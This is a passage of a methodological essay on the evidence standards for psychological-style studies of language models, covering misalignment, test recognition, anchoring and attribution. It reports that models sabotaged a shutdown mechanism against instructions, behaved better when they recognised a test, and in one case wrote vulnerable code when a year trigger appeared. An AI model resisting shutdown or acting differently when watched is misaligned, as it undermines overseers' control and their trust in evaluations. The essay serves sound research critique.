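Even when a behaviour is real, its name can suggest an untested cause. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that describes AI failures in terms such as deception and self-preservation. In one study, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when instructed to allow it. Later researchers traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. Self-preservation and task completion could each lead a model to block a shutdown, so an experimenter would have to vary the two motives separately.

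Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained further on narrow harmful material may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

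They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are unusual but harmless. Under their scoring, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A study that found 6% misalignment after harmful training therefore could not attribute it to the harm in the material. If the study found 20% with the same judge, this baseline would not account for most of the effect. Researchers can address the problem by including this kind of harmless training as a control and reporting results for several judges.

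The problem remains when researchers examine a model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two classifiers meant to detect deception from that activity, and both could raise false alarms on honest text that shared surface features with deceptive text. They want researchers to provide different evidence for claims about what a model does, what practical effect that behaviour has and what causes it, but they do not reject the research or its human-like vocabulary.

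### Models that recognise a test

People who take part in experiments sometimes guess the purpose and change their behaviour, and language models can do something similar. Evaluators have found that recent models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. In several safety tests, models misbehaved less often when they had written such a remark. That alone is weak evidence that recognising a test changes their behaviour, because scenarios that look artificial may differ in other ways. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising a test, models sometimes misbehaved more often, which is stronger evidence.

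Repeating a test will not expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises the test. The models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024 show how small a cue can change behaviour. Researchers can build tests from realistic requests, or run the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. Even if the results match, the version meant to have no such signs may still contain a cue that the researchers missed.

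A similar gap can arise even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race may trigger caution that a model learned in training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

### Effects without a theory

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) argue that psychology has weak theoretical foundations and gives too much weight to experimental tasks and "testing for effects". They also argue that AI research tends to mistake its products for theories of cognition, or even for minds. They fear that researchers who combine the fields will combine these weaknesses. Better controls would not fully address this criticism. Their main concern is the study of human cognition, and van Rooij warns in a Radboud University article against treating AI as a "cheat code" for it.

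The objection also applies to experiments whose subject is the model itself. An effect is a difference between conditions, and finding one gives researchers something to explain but not the explanation. Effects are also cheap to find in language models, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts and settings in an afternoon. With 40 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is

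$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

A good theory would predict how large an effect should be and when it should disappear. Some of the experiments on models come close. The theory behind the visual-search experiments predicts how much longer a search should take when there is no target, and the explanations of GPT-4's faux pas answers predicted different responses to a new question. Many questionnaire studies have no such prediction to test. Van Rooij and Guest do not think psychology and AI must separate, but they would consider a longer list of biases found in language models little progress by itself.

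### The controls that a claimed bias needs

Lin responds to such problems with a framework that requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. It combines two traditions in psychology, one about whether a test measures what it should and the other about whether an experiment supports a causal conclusion. Using a model to sort texts requires only accuracy and consistency. Describing the model's behaviour in psychological terms requires evidence of construct validity, and claiming that it simulates people requires a match with human data. The most ambitious claim, that a model works like a human mind, also requires evidence about its internal mechanisms.

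Anchoring, a well-known human bias, shows what this involves. People who first consider a high number tend to give higher estimates, even if the number is irrelevant. Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether a river is longer or shorter than 500 km and then asks for its length, and the model estimates 900 km. When the first number is 5,000 km, it estimates 1,800 km. The strength of the effect is

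$$\frac{1{,}800 - 900}{5{,}000 - 500} = 0.2$$

so the estimate moves by a fifth of the difference between the two numbers. Several other explanations would fit this result.

| Other explanation | Control condition | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats the number as a hint | Say that a random draw produced the number | The shift disappears |
| The model repeats a published experiment | Ask new questions about obscure quantities | The shift appears only for well-known questions |
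| The wording causes the shift | Combine both numbers with several wordings and orders | The shift appears in only one format |
| The model recognises an experiment | Put the task inside an ordinary request, such as valuing a used car | The shift appears only in the quiz |
| The model or its settings changed | Fix the version and settings, and mix the conditions in random order | The shift disappears |

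The first explanation is especially hard to rule out. In a study that Lin describes, researchers raised the price of a product in the prompt from $5 to $8, and the model responded as if competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too. Its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention that changes more than the intended variable a "fat-hand" intervention. Telling the model about the experiment restored a plausible demand curve, but it could also have changed the decision process the researchers wanted to study.

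Anchoring experiments have the same difficulty. Telling a model that the anchor is random gives it no reason to treat the number as a hint, but may also help it recognise the experiment, because a classic study on people produced the anchor with a wheel of fortune. Since controlling for one problem can make another worse, the experimenter needs to compare several versions of the test instead of relying on one.

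The number of answers can also give false confidence. Suppose the experimenter asks 40 questions 25 times each in every condition, for 1,000 answers per condition. Answers to the same question resemble one another, and if their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1 + (25 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 77$$

Treating the answers as if they came from 1,000 independent participants would make the standard error about 3.6 times too small. Repeating the questions more often cannot raise the effective sample size above 80, so the experimenter should write more questions. Taylor and Taylor's advice to generalise over stimuli instead of participants leads to the same design.

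If the shift remains after all of this, the experimenter can say that, on questions of this kind, this version of the model adjusts its estimates towards irrelevant numbers. To call the bias human-like, they would have to give people the same questions and find that the effect grows and shrinks under the same conditions. Lin also recommends registering the comparisons in advance, which guards against searching for chance effects but does not supply the theory that van Rooij and Guest say is missing.

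### Which of these threats also affect attribution

Attribution also has problems with wording and labels. A change of format that alters the model's answer can also alter the attribution scores, and so can the choice of baseline. Researchers who wrote that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver read a human-like state into a saliency map, much as others have read self-preservation into a blocked shutdown. Construct validity is also a problem, because a score may not measure what users mean by "importance". Trying several methods and showing only the most convincing map is as misleading as reporting only the prompt that worked.

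Contaminated test questions, misleading self-reports and models' ability to recognise tests mainly threaten behavioural tests, because these tests use a model's answers as evidence of an ability or a disposition. So do badly designed stimuli, such as the cue-conflict pictures in which texture also filled the background. An attribution method only divides the model's output among the input features, so its scores can be correct even if the model memorised the answer or would give it only in a test. But these problems can still mislead a researcher who uses the scores to explain how the model behaves in ordinary use.

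Attribution could even have revealed LLaMA2-70B's habit in the faux pas test. If a researcher had used a neutral story as the baseline for one that implied knowledge, the scores from a complete method would have added up to roughly zero, because the model responded to both stories in much the same way. But the researcher could only have chosen that baseline after thinking of the control condition that Strachan and colleagues used.
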